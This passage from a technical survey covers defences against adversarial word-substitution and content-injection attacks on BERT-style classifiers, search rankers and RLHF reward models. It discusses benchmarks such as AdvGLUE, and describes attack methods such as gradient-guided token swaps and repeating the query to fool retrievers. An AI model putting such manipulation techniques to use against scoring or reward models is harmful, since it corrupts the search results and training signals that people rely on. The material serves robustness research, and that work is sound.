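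Training with A2T gave little protection against TextFooler on SNLI, probably because many of TextFooler's substitutions never appear in A2T's training examples. Both attacks take synonyms from the same word vectors, but A2T has stricter limits on acceptable substitutions, which is why it succeeds on only 53.3% of attempts against an ordinary BERT while TextFooler succeeds on 97.5%.

The A2T-MLM variant takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions, as BAE does. On SNLI it reduced BAE's success rate from 76.7% to 60.9%, but TextFooler's only to 94.1% and PWWS's to 97.5%. So resistance seems to depend partly on whether the training and test attacks use similar kinds of substitutes. The variant also lowered clean accuracy on SNLI from 90.3% to 87.9% and transfer accuracy on MNLI from 73.3% to 70.9%. The paper suggests that BERT's predictions often change the meaning, in which case the model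 trains on wrong labels. That would also distort the attack scores, because a model that correctly changes its answer counts as fooled.

A2T itself caused almost no loss of accuracy on SNLI. Clean accuracy was 90.2% and transfer accuracy on MNLI was 73.8%, both within half a point of ordinary training. With TextFooler as the test, it would be hard to defend a claim that A2T makes a language inference model robust without lowering its accuracy, although these two figures and the 70.7% reduction could support one.

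### A common test for eleven defences

Comparing defences across papers is difficult because each paper sets its own limits for the attacker. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT under the same limits:

- The altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 possible substitutes.
- The attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news story and 10% in a film review.
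- The number of queries may not exceed 50 times the number of words.

The defences also had no access to the attacker's list of synonyms. DNE, which trains a model on the region between the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, scored 28.7% under TextFooler when trained with DNE's own list and 44.9% when trained with the attacker's. The two lists still overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defenders' list also appeared in the attacker's, and for these words the attacker's list covered 73% of the synonyms.

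The datasets were IMDB and AG News, a collection of news stories labelled by topic, with four topics in all. The benchmark has no inference data. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under two of the three attacks for some of the defences.

| Training | AG News clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
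| Altered texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TAVAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

FreeLB and TAVAT never train on altered words, yet they raise accuracy under attack by 12 to 19 points and clean accuracy slightly. Perturbing embeddings therefore gives some protection against real substitutions, at least when classifying texts of this length. TAVAT's stored perturbations add no measurable protection. Each score under attack comes from 1,000 texts, so a difference of two or three points between FreeLB and TAVAT could be due to chance.

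Training on texts with substituted words defends against TextFooler better than FreeLB does on AG News, but much less well on IMDB. Li and colleagues note that this training requires knowing the attacker's algorithm in advance, which gives it an advantage over the other defences.

SAFER and RanMASK answer each query by combining the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. In the table, they do this by averaging the model's scores. When SAFER instead counted votes, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the attacker's loss of information. The copies vote almost unanimously, so a substitution that brings the model closer to an error leaves the result unchanged, and the attack can't detect the progress. A high score under attack can therefore mean either that few harmful substitutions exist or that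 this attack has trouble finding them.

### Larger perturbations and longer searches

FreeLB++, which had the best results on IMDB, is Li and colleagues' version of FreeLB. It removes the bound on the perturbation and takes many more steps. Each step has a fixed length, so the number of steps limits how large the perturbation can get. On AG News, clean accuracy was highest with 5 steps, and accuracy under attack was highest with 30. Researchers in this field usually choose settings by clean accuracy, which here would give them far too few steps for the most protection. Training with 30 steps also takes about ten times as long as FreeLB with the two or three steps that Zhu and colleagues used on GLUE.

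In a separate experiment on AG News, Li and colleagues varied the bound. The figures are accuracies under attack.

| Bound | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5 | 43.6 | 21.8 | 31.5 |
| 0.1 | 36.1 | 40.0 | 43.6 | 45.1 |
| 1, or no bound | 45.8 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 45.3 |

A larger perturbation bound makes PGD more robust to both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but makes FreeLB more robust only to TextFooler. With a bound of 1, PGD does about as well as FreeLB against TextFooler and slightly better against BERT-Attack. PGD therefore ranked low in the main comparison largely because its perturbations were small. Larger perturbations have little effect on clean accuracy, which stays between 94.9% and 95.5% throughout.

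Li and colleagues ran the other defences with the settings from their original papers, several of which had aimed for clean accuracy. For FreeLB++, they used the number of steps that worked best under attack, and this tuning may explain part of its lead. FreeLB++ also did not lead in every test. Against BERT-Attack on AG News, for example, it came seventh of the eleven defences, behind both FreeLB and TAVAT.

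### A test on inference data from 2025

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, used a similar set of defences on eight datasets, including SICK, which consists of sentence pairs labelled for entailment. Their own method, PURE, involves no perturbations. It changes how BERT summarises a text and then fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way.

Let $X$ be the matrix of BERT's final vectors for one text, with a row for each word piece. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the largest part of these vectors, known as the top principal component, and removes it:

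$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

It then combines the remaining vectors into one summary, using a form of attention with no trainable parameters. Common words tend to align with the top component, and Wang and colleagues argue that such a dominant direction gives an attacker a predictable way to change the prediction.

These are the results for BERT-base on SICK. TextBugger alters letters as well as words.

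| Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| PGD | 86.2 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| FreeLB | 88.8 | 28.1 | 31.8 | 31.0 |
| TAVAT | 87.9 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 35.6 |
| PURE | 84.3 | 38.7 | 38.5 | 39.6 |

Of the four defences, FreeLB has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest accuracy under attack, while PURE has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under two of the three attacks. Under PWWS, PGD leaves more answers correct (40.3% against 39.6%), but PURE has a slightly lower attack success rate (53.0% against 53.3%) because it had fewer correct answers before the attack. PURE's main practical advantage over PGD is faster training. On the paraphrase task MRPC, it took 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 3.3 times for PGD.

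It is less clear how much of PURE's protection comes from removing the component. On the film-review task SST-2, ordinary BERT scored 6.3% under TextFooler. Removing the component alone raised this to 10.3%, the new attention step alone to 16.1%, and the two together to 30.4%.

Randomness may also contribute to PURE's robustness, because PURE finds the component with an approximate method that uses random numbers. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where ordinary BERT scored 2.3%. The exact version also had much lower clean accuracy on MRPC, so that run may have trained badly. Wang and colleagues speculate that an unpredictable calculation makes attacks harder to construct. If so, some of PURE's score has the same weakness as SAFER's votes, and an attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers might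 do better.

Wang and Wang rely on randomness more openly. Their defence swaps random words for synonyms, both during training and in every text the model receives afterwards. It raised an older network's accuracy on film reviews under PWWS from 26.3% to 82.2%. Again, it is hard to tell how much of this gain would remain against an attacker that accounted for the random swaps.

Wang and colleagues tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the attack library they used has few methods published after 2021. PURE was less effective on Qwen2.5, a newer kind of text-generating model. Removing the top component raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not improve it under the other two attacks. Removing the top three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%.

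### Where this leaves TAT

Pereira and colleagues did not test TAT against word substitutions, and neither Li and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues included it among their defences. FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 7 points on SICK and 12 on AG News, which suggests that TAT might also give modest protection. But protection against TextFooler grew with the size of the perturbation, and the bound in the TAT paper is a thousandth of the smallest one that Li and colleagues tried. The TAT bound does, however, limit each number in the perturbation separately rather than the perturbation's total length.

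The missing experiment would take little compute, because at TextFooler's average of 78 queries per pair, attacking 1,000 MNLI pairs takes about 78,000 short queries per model. Running the attack on ordinary, VAT-trained and TAT-trained copies of BERT would show whether either the smoothness penalty or the choice of target label makes a model harder to fool.

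## AdvGLUE: robustly trained models under fourteen attacks

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a fixed benchmark for comparing defences. In the comparisons so far, the people who proposed a defence usually chose the attacks used to test it. AdvGLUE contains altered examples from five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI). Models train on the ordinary GLUE data, so existing GLUE models can be tested on AdvGLUE without further training. Wang and colleagues tested SMART and FreeLB but not TAT. Of the methods they tested, SMART is the most closely related to TAT.

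### Fourteen attacks and two filters

Five of the fourteen attacks change single words. They include TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, PSO and TextBugger, and a new one, CompAttack, which combines synonyms, typos and substitutes suggested by BERT. Another five work on whole sentences, by paraphrasing them or by appending something irrelevant, such as a random web address. The last four are sets of examples that people wrote directly or produced from templates. ANLI is one of them. Here is an MNLI example from each level:

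| Level | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "uh-huh how about any mathcing programs" | "What about matching programs?" | entailment | contradiction |
| Sentence | "You and your friends are not welcome here, said Severn." | "Severn said the people were not welcome there and true is true." | entailment | contradiction |
| Human-written | (a passage about a Slovak model who was twice on the cover of *Vogue Italia*) | "Filipcikova lives in Italy." | neutral | contradiction |

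Wang and colleagues ran the automatic attacks against three *surrogate* models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. They kept an altered example only if it fooled all three. They also discarded word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and kept only the paraphrases that an automatic measure rated closest to the original. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example, and it entered the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

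Wang and colleagues considered the appended distractions and the human-written examples already valid, so they added a sample of them without applying these filters. These make up 773 of the 1,864 MNLI test items, or 41%. Of the rest, 402 are typo-based and only 69 come from TextFooler.

### What the annotators rejected

The AdvGLUE paper's best-known finding is that around 90% of automatically generated examples either change the meaning or mislead people too. The paper's own breakdown supports something weaker. These are the averages for the five word-level attacks on MNLI:

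| What happened to a successful attack | Share |
|---|---|
| It did not fool all three surrogates | 41.4% |
| It changed too many words | 39.4% |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed on a label | 8.6% |
| The annotators agreed on a different label | 5.0% |
| It entered the benchmark | 5.6% |

A program removed most of the examples, leaving about 19% for the annotators, who rejected 71% of those. On the other four tasks, they rejected between 53% and 70% of the examples they saw.

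The rejection rate also depends heavily on the attack. On MNLI, annotators rejected 35% of TextBugger's examples, 78% of TextFooler's and 83% of CompAttack's. Readers can still understand a misspelled word, but a near-synonym may change what the sentence claims. This is largely why the benchmark has many typos and few TextFooler examples.

These rates probably overstate how often the attacks produce invalid examples. If a substitution changes the correct label, three competent models should all change their answers, so requiring an example to fool all three will tend to collect invalid ones. The annotators also made mistakes. Their majority vote matched the gold label on 85 of 100 unaltered MNLI pairs, so the human filter would have rejected at least 15% of them. Using a looser check, Jin and colleagues had found that 85% of SNLI pairs kept the same label after TextFooler's changes.

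This uncertainty greatly affects success rates. TextFooler changed 61.5% of the surrogates' correct answers on MNLI. If 85% of those examples kept their label, the attack caused an error on about 52% of its attempts. If only 22% did, as AdvGLUE's annotators judged for the examples they saw, the figure is about 14%. Without human checks, the reported success rate would be 61.5% in both cases. Unchecked rates can also put defences in the wrong order, since a model that is less sensitive to meaning may score as more robust.

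The filters did not catch every flawed example. One QQP example in the paper pairs "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" with "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" (MMA is mixed martial arts). The attack rewrites the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean much the same thing, but the gold label is still "not equivalent".

Wang and colleagues report a human accuracy of 89% on the filtered MNLI examples, calculated by comparing one random annotator with the majority. But they had kept only examples on which at least four of five annotators agreed, so this figure had to fall roughly between 80% and 100%. It therefore gives little independent evidence that people find the items easy.

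### How much robust training recovers

The table gives accuracy on MNLI and the average over the five tasks. Clean scores come from GLUE's development data, and the clean MNLI column uses the matched set. All models are the large versions. InfoBERT is a training method based on information theory. Its developers had tested it against automatic attacks.

| Model | MNLI, clean | MNLI, AdvGLUE (matched / mismatched) | Average, clean | Average, AdvGLUE |
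|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 28.7 / 27.1 | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT with SMART | 84.7 | 26.9 / 23.3 | 85.7 | 30.3 |
| RoBERTa | 89.7 | 50.8 / 39.6 | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 90.8 | 45.6 / 36.1 | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 90.6 | 31.6 / 27.6 | 92.3 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.7 | 50.4 / 41.3 | 89.1 | 46.0 |
| ELECTRA | 90.7 | 14.6 / 20.2 | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| DeBERTa | 91.0 | 58.4 / 52.5 | 92.7 | 60.9 |

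Every model does far worse on AdvGLUE than on clean data. ELECTRA, another pre-trained model of BERT's generation, has the highest clean average in the paper, 93.16, but averages 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

Ordinary RoBERTa loses 41.2 points on AdvGLUE. SMART recovers 3.5 of those points, or about 8%, and FreeLB recovers 0.3. (The paper's text gives SMART's gain as 3.71, which doesn't match its table.) InfoBERT scores 4.2 points below ordinary RoBERTa, and SMART lowers BERT's score by 3.4 points. On MNLI, the only improvement over ordinary training is InfoBERT's 1.6 points on the mismatched items. Several people who built the benchmark had also helped develop these three methods, so they had no obvious reason to make the methods look bad.

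SMART's gain with RoBERTa comes from a single task, RTE, where accuracy rises from 45.4% to 70.4% on 304 test items. Over the other four tasks, SMART averages 49.5 and ordinary RoBERTa 51.4. RTE also has the least training data of the five tasks, and its clean accuracy had gained the most from these methods. Regularisation on a small dataset could explain this result as well as resistance to attacks could.

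FreeLB's results vary more across tasks. It scores 17 points higher than ordinary RoBERTa on RTE and 10 higher on QNLI, but 19 lower on matched MNLI, where it does about as well as guessing. Wang and colleagues report one score per model, with no spread over seeds. This is weak evidence for either method, because scores on unfamiliar data can differ a lot between runs.

### Results by kind of alteration

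Each score below is the average over the tasks that include that kind of alteration. The last four rows are the human-written sets.

| Alteration | Items | BERT | BERT, SMART | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, SMART | RoBERTa, FreeLB | RoBERTa, InfoBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 431 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 56.5 | 62.9 | 52.0 | 55.5 |
| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 53.2 | 55.8 |
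| BERT's suggestions (BERT-ATTACK) | 324 | 45.2 | 42.9 | 60.5 | 65.1 | 52.9 | 59.0 |
| HowNet substitutes (PSO) | 496 | 45.9 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 62.7 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Combinations (CompAttack) | 362 | 33.9 | 30.8 | 55.9 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| Paraphrases | 672 | 44.9 | 40.7 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 44.6 |
| Distractions | 1,013 | 24.2 | 16.6 | 41.9 | 40.1 | 37.7 | 31.5 |
| Negation and time (CheckList) | 303 | 16.3 | 8.2 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 66.9 | 34.3 |
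| Numbers (StressTest) | 194 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 42.3 |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 57 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 64.9 | 43.9 |

With RoBERTa, SMART improves on ordinary training for all five word-level attacks, by 6.0 points on average. This looks like a benefit of training for steady predictions near each input, though much of the gain could come from RTE alone. RTE counts for a fifth of each word-level average however few items it contributes, so a 25-point gain on RTE would add about 5 points to each average. With BERT, SMART helps only against TextFooler.

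No method helps against distractions. SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT all score below ordinary RoBERTa on them, by 2 to 10 points, and SMART lowers BERT's score by 8 points. This is roughly as expected, since perturbing embeddings can't imitate added words, although ALUM's gain on Adversarial SQuAD suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

FreeLB does best on three of the four human-written sets. On Adversarial SQuAD, it gets 17 more of the 57 items right than ordinary RoBERTa. The correct label for all 57 is "not answered", so a model that predicted this label more often would score higher even if its comprehension were no better. FreeLB's 29-point lead on CheckList's templates is stronger evidence, but a model probably gets items from the same template right or wrong together, as happens in HANS.

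### A test made from other models' mistakes

Wang and colleagues kept the word-level items and paraphrases because they fooled three surrogate models, one BERT and two versions of RoBERTa, so each surrogate would score 0% on them. The BERT and RoBERTa in the results were fine-tuned separately with different random seeds, and this RoBERTa averages between 50% and 60% on the five word-level attacks.

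Most of the mistakes in the word-level set were therefore specific to individual training runs. Retraining RoBERTa with a new seed raised its accuracy from 0% to about 56%, and SMART added another six points. The A2T experiments lack this control, which is needed because a defence shouldn't be credited with avoiding errors that a second run of ordinary training would also have avoided.

The selection also makes the drop from clean accuracy hard to interpret. Accuracy under attack normally counts the texts on which the attack fails, but AdvGLUE leaves them out. An attacker could therefore reduce RoBERTa's accuracy by more or less than the 41 points measured on AdvGLUE.

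Models related to the surrogates are likely to lose the most points, since they share more of the surrogates' mistakes. DeBERTa beats RoBERTa by 1.2 points on clean data and by 10.7 on AdvGLUE, and some of the extra lead may come from making different mistakes from the surrogates. Bowman and Dahl (2021) had raised this concern about such benchmarks in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge it, but reply that ELECTRA scores lower than RoBERTa even though it was not a surrogate, which suggests that the items expose weaknesses common to many models.

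ELECTRA's scores are a weak basis for that reply. It beats RoBERTa on SST-2, QNLI and QQP, and its low average comes entirely from MNLI and RTE. On RTE, a two-label task, it gets 23.0% right, which is below BERT and far below guessing. If its two labels had been swapped by mistake, its true score would be 77.0%, between those of two other tested models, ALBERT (73.0%) and DeBERTa (79.0%). Wrongly ordered labels could also explain its 14.6% on matched MNLI, and perhaps why FreeLB does so badly there. Nothing in the paper confirms such an error, but ELECTRA's fall from 93.16 to 41.69 is an unreliable example of what attacks do to a good model.

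The way AdvGLUE's examples were selected doesn't explain why SMART and FreeLB gain so little over ordinary RoBERTa. Both change how RoBERTa is trained, which should make their mistakes differ from the surrogate models' at least as much as a new random seed does. If anything, the comparison favours them.

AdvGLUE is also limited because its items never change. An *adaptive* attack is designed with the defence in mind and searches for the defended model's remaining weaknesses, which AdvGLUE can't do. Low scores are informative, because a defence that fails on old examples is unlikely to withstand new ones, but high scores are much less so. For instance, SAFER's majority vote stopped TextFooler largely by keeping the attacker from seeing its progress, and a fixed test can't probe that kind of defence.

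### Newer models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) introduced a successor, AdvGLUE++, built with word-level attacks against three newer chat models (Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B), and used the resulting texts to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This brought the attacks closer to the models of the time, but AdvGLUE++ is still a fixed set of texts, like AdvGLUE.

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, ran both benchmarks on models available in April 2025. These are averages over the five tasks, with the MNLI scores beside them:

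| Model | AdvGLUE, MNLI | AdvGLUE, average | AdvGLUE++, MNLI | AdvGLUE++, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 74.4 | 76.8 | 60.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.7 | 75.6 | 45.4 | 55.8 |
| Grok 3 | 53.7 | 74.8 | 27.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 71.1 | 35.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2 | 68.3 | 22.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.3 | 41.1 | 13.2 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 14.1 | 29.4 | 7.1 | 16.2 |

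The best average on AdvGLUE is about 14 points above DeBERTa's, which is 62.7 when calculated the same way. The comparison is loose because Deniz and colleagues used 576 prompts, and their scores appear to come from the published development set rather than the hidden test set. GPT-4o's 50.4%, for example, equals 61 correct answers out of the 121 matched MNLI pairs in the development set. The published items have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have seen them in training.

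Deniz and colleagues report no clean scores for the same tasks, so their results don't directly show whether the gap between clean and adversarial scores has narrowed. It probably has on RTE, where the top four models in the table get 88–91% of the altered pairs right, about what DeBERTa scored on unaltered ones. The change on MNLI cannot be determined. When a model answers from a prompt, without training on MNLI's labels, its answers may differ from those labels on unaltered pairs too, and GPT-4o's low score could partly reflect that.

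Larger Llama models score higher, averaging 39.2 with 1 billion parameters, 51.9 with 3 billion and 68.3 with 8 billion, but the larger Qwen model does worse than the smaller one. Qwen's score of 14.1% on a three-label task is well below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were not in the required format. The same probably applies to two Qwen models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which got none of the 81 RTE pairs right. Deniz and colleagues take these low scores as evidence of poor robustness. *DecodingTrust* avoids this ambiguity by separately reporting how often a model gives no usable answer. The comparison also doesn't show the effect of instruction tuning, because all of its open models had been tuned to follow instructions.

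The lower scores on AdvGLUE++ may reflect wrong labels rather than stronger attacks. On its QQP and RTE items, the four leading models all score between 43% and 50%, and ALLaM-7B, a much smaller model, beats them on QQP with 53.9%. Wrong labels could explain why strong and weak models all score near chance. Deniz and colleagues describe no human check of AdvGLUE++, and verifying its 38,054 prompts would take a great deal of labour.

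Researchers were still using AdvGLUE++ in November 2025. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, subtracts accuracy on the altered inputs from accuracy on the clean ones, a comparison missing from the aiXamine scores. Adding more benchmarks would not necessarily test more kinds of attack. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ and two newer benchmarks, PromptRobust and eBench, as the main adversarial tests that contain misspellings. All four generate them with TextBugger, so a model that had learned to handle TextBugger's typos could look robust on all of them.

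## Search and reward models: does training against one kind of attack help against another?

None of the defences compared on AdvGLUE involved training on altered text, so that comparison can't show whether training against one kind of attack, such as typos, also protects a model against another, such as inserted sentences. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using models that give texts scores instead of labels. They trained each copy of a model against one kind of attack, then ran every kind of attack on every copy.

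### Models that score texts

- A *dense retriever* turns a search query and each passage into separate vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the two.
- A *reranker* processes the query and a passage together, and re-sorts a short list of passages from an earlier search.
- A *reward model* scores a reply to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

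The retriever in the study is a BERT-base model, the reranker has 0.6 billion parameters and the main reward model has 3 billion. All three train with the cross-entropy loss, with candidate texts in place of labels:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(d^+)}}{\sum_d e^{s(d)}}.$$

Here $s(d)$ is the score of text $d$, and $d^+$ is the text that should score highest. For search, the sum covers one relevant passage and seven irrelevant ones. For a reward model, it covers a reply that people chose and one they rejected. If the chosen reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the chosen reply gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

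### Swapping words and inserting content

*Swap attacks* start from an irrelevant passage or a rejected reply and edit it until it beats the text that should win. Tamber and colleagues used three kinds of edit. Simple edits add, delete or swap characters and words at random. Predicted-word swaps take substitutes from a newer relative of BERT, much as BAE does. Gradient-guided swaps follow an older attack called HotFlip, which estimates the effect of replacing one token (a word or word piece) with another as

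$$\Delta s\approx(e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}})\cdot\nabla_e s,$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the tokens' embeddings and $\nabla_e s$ is the slope of the score at the old one.

Unlike TextFooler, these attacks don't limit how far the meaning may drift. In one case, 40 gradient-guided swaps turned half of a passage about trees into nonsense, and the passage then ranked first for the query "is caffeine an narcotic". Predicted-word swaps sometimes change the score a text should get. A rejected reply explaining how to build a generator of racial slurs eventually outscored a refusal, but by then it ended with a garbled statement that generating racist content is illegal. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some rises in score after these swaps may be legitimate.

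*Content injection* adds new text to a passage without changing the original text. Tamber and Lin (2025) studied it in search systems in *Illusions of Relevance*. When they inserted a random sentence at the start of relevant passages, GPT-4o still rated 53% of them "perfectly relevant", the top score on a four-point scale. Inserting the query into an irrelevant passage hardly ever fooled GPT-4o, but it worked on retrievers. When they put the query three times at the start of a string of random words, one retriever ranked the resulting text first in 43.5% of trials. Classifiers trained to detect inserted content often missed it, especially in unfamiliar subjects.

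The 2026 study uses different success criteria for the two kinds of insertion. Inserting a query counts as a success if an irrelevant passage then ranks first, while inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text counts as a success if the score rises at all. Success rates can therefore be compared between training methods for the same attack, but not between attacks.

### Five ways to train

For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the program makes one alteration to each training text and adds a penalty if the score goes up:

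$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

where $x'$ is the altered text and $w$ is the penalty's weight. If the score rises from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is $0.09w$, and if it falls to 1.5, there is none. SMART's penalty, by contrast, applies to changes in either direction. The search models also train on inserted queries, with a penalty when an irrelevant passage containing the query outscores the relevant one.

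Embedding training takes a single PGD step from a random start and adds the loss at the perturbed embeddings to the ordinary loss. Paraphrase training penalises any difference in score between a text and a machine-written paraphrase of it.

Tamber and colleagues trained each version at three strengths. They chose the medium one for its low loss on unaltered held-out data.

### The grid

These are the results at medium strength. The swap columns give the average number of edits the attacker needed, counting a failed attack as 512 edits, so higher is better. The insertion columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. For the search models, effectiveness is a ranking score out of 100, averaged over twelve test collections. For the reward model, it is accuracy in picking the preferred reply.

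| Model and training | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Predicted-word swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever**, ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 4.31 | 57.0 |
| simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 3.48 | 57.4 |
| gradient swaps | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 3.74 | 56.8 |
| embeddings (PGD) | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 3.99 | 58.1 |
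| inserted content | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 | 1.70 | 57.0 |
| paraphrases | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 3.88 | 57.3 |
| combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4 | 1.28 | 57.7 |
| **Reranker**, ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1 | 3.08 | 61.5 |
| simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0 | 3.05 | 62.1 |
| gradient swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8 | 2.96 | 61.5 |
| embeddings (PGD) | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1 | 3.29 | 62.2 |
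| inserted content | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 61.9 |
| paraphrases | 114 | 55.4 | 87.5 | 21.1 | 2.57 | 62.3 |
| combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 62.4 |
| **Reward model**, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33 | – | 63.3 |
| simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79 | – | 63.0 |
| gradient swaps | 226 | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04 | – | 63.2 |
| embeddings (PGD) | 148 | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99 | – | 63.3 |
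| inserted content | 163 | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03 | – | 63.4 |
| paraphrases | 128 | 118 | 61.3 | 2.23 | – | 62.7 |
| combined | 276 | 272 | 83.1 | 0.03 | – | 62.9 |

Training on one kind of swap helps against the others. For the retriever, training on simple edits protects slightly better against gradient-guided swaps than training on those swaps does. This is more encouraging than A2T's weak transfer to TextFooler on SNLI, although the measures differ. Counting edits can show an improvement that a success rate would miss, and most of these attacks eventually succeed. Predicted-word swaps succeed against every medium-strength model in the table at least 90% of the time.

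Training on swaps or perturbed embeddings protects much less against inserted content. On the retriever, it lowers the success rate of inserted sentences from 31.2% to between 28% and 30%, while training on insertions lowers it to 10.2%. On the reranker, training on simple edits makes inserted sentences slightly more successful, and at the weakest strength their success rate rises to 28.9%.

PGD might have done better with larger perturbations, as it did against TextFooler in tests by Li and colleagues. Quadrupling the retriever's medium bound on perturbation size, about 0.004, raised the number of simple edits needed from 80 to 124, but lowered the success rate of inserted sentences only from 28.2% to 27.0%. At least in this range, a larger bound doesn't solve the problem of inserted content.

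Training on inserted content leaves the retriever about as vulnerable to swaps as before and makes the reranker slightly more vulnerable. The reward model, however, withstands more edits of all three kinds after training on insertions, and more than it does after PGD training.

### Why transfer might run one way

Tamber and colleagues say swap training fails because insertion exploits weaknesses that training on substitutions or PGD doesn't cover well. They don't explain why insertion training helps the reward model against swaps.

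One conjecture is that insertion training teaches the reward model to give no credit for out-of-place material. A long swap attack fills a reply with such material, so insertion training would help against it too. Training on single swaps wouldn't teach the model to ignore a fluent sentence of normal words. In search, an attacker can instead gain by adding words related to the query, and the attacks in the published caffeine examples do add words such as "coffee". Training a search model to ignore unrelated sentences would do little to stop this.

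The exception could also come from the baseline. Tamber and colleagues trained fifteen reward models, each with one of five methods at one of three strengths, and all of them withstood more simple edits and more predicted-word swaps than the ordinary model. Even the weakest paraphrase training raised the number of simple edits withstood from 98 to 158, close to the 163 after insertion training. Any extra training signal may help this reward model, or the ordinary model may have come from an unlucky training run. The study reports one result per setting, and its significance tests cover variation between prompts, not between training runs.

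Swap training also has little room to improve the reward model's resistance to insertion, because inserted sentences raise the ordinary model's score only 2.33% of the time. PGD changes this figure to 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% as its strength increases, which looks more like noise than an effect of training. The evidence for one-way transfer is therefore weak, but the results for the search models show clearly that neither kind of training can replace the other.

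### Performance on ordinary inputs

The retriever became more robust without losing effectiveness. PGD helped it most, raising its average score across twelve test collections from 57.0 to 58.1. The average gain was 1.4 points on the five collections that come from the sources of its training data and 0.9 on the other seven, so PGD also improved transfer to less familiar data.

With the strongest PGD setting, the retriever's score on Natural Questions, a collection of real search questions, fell from 51.6 to 42.5, even though its average score of 57.3 was slightly higher than with ordinary training. No medium-strength method changed the reward model's accuracy by more than 0.6 points.

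### Combining the methods

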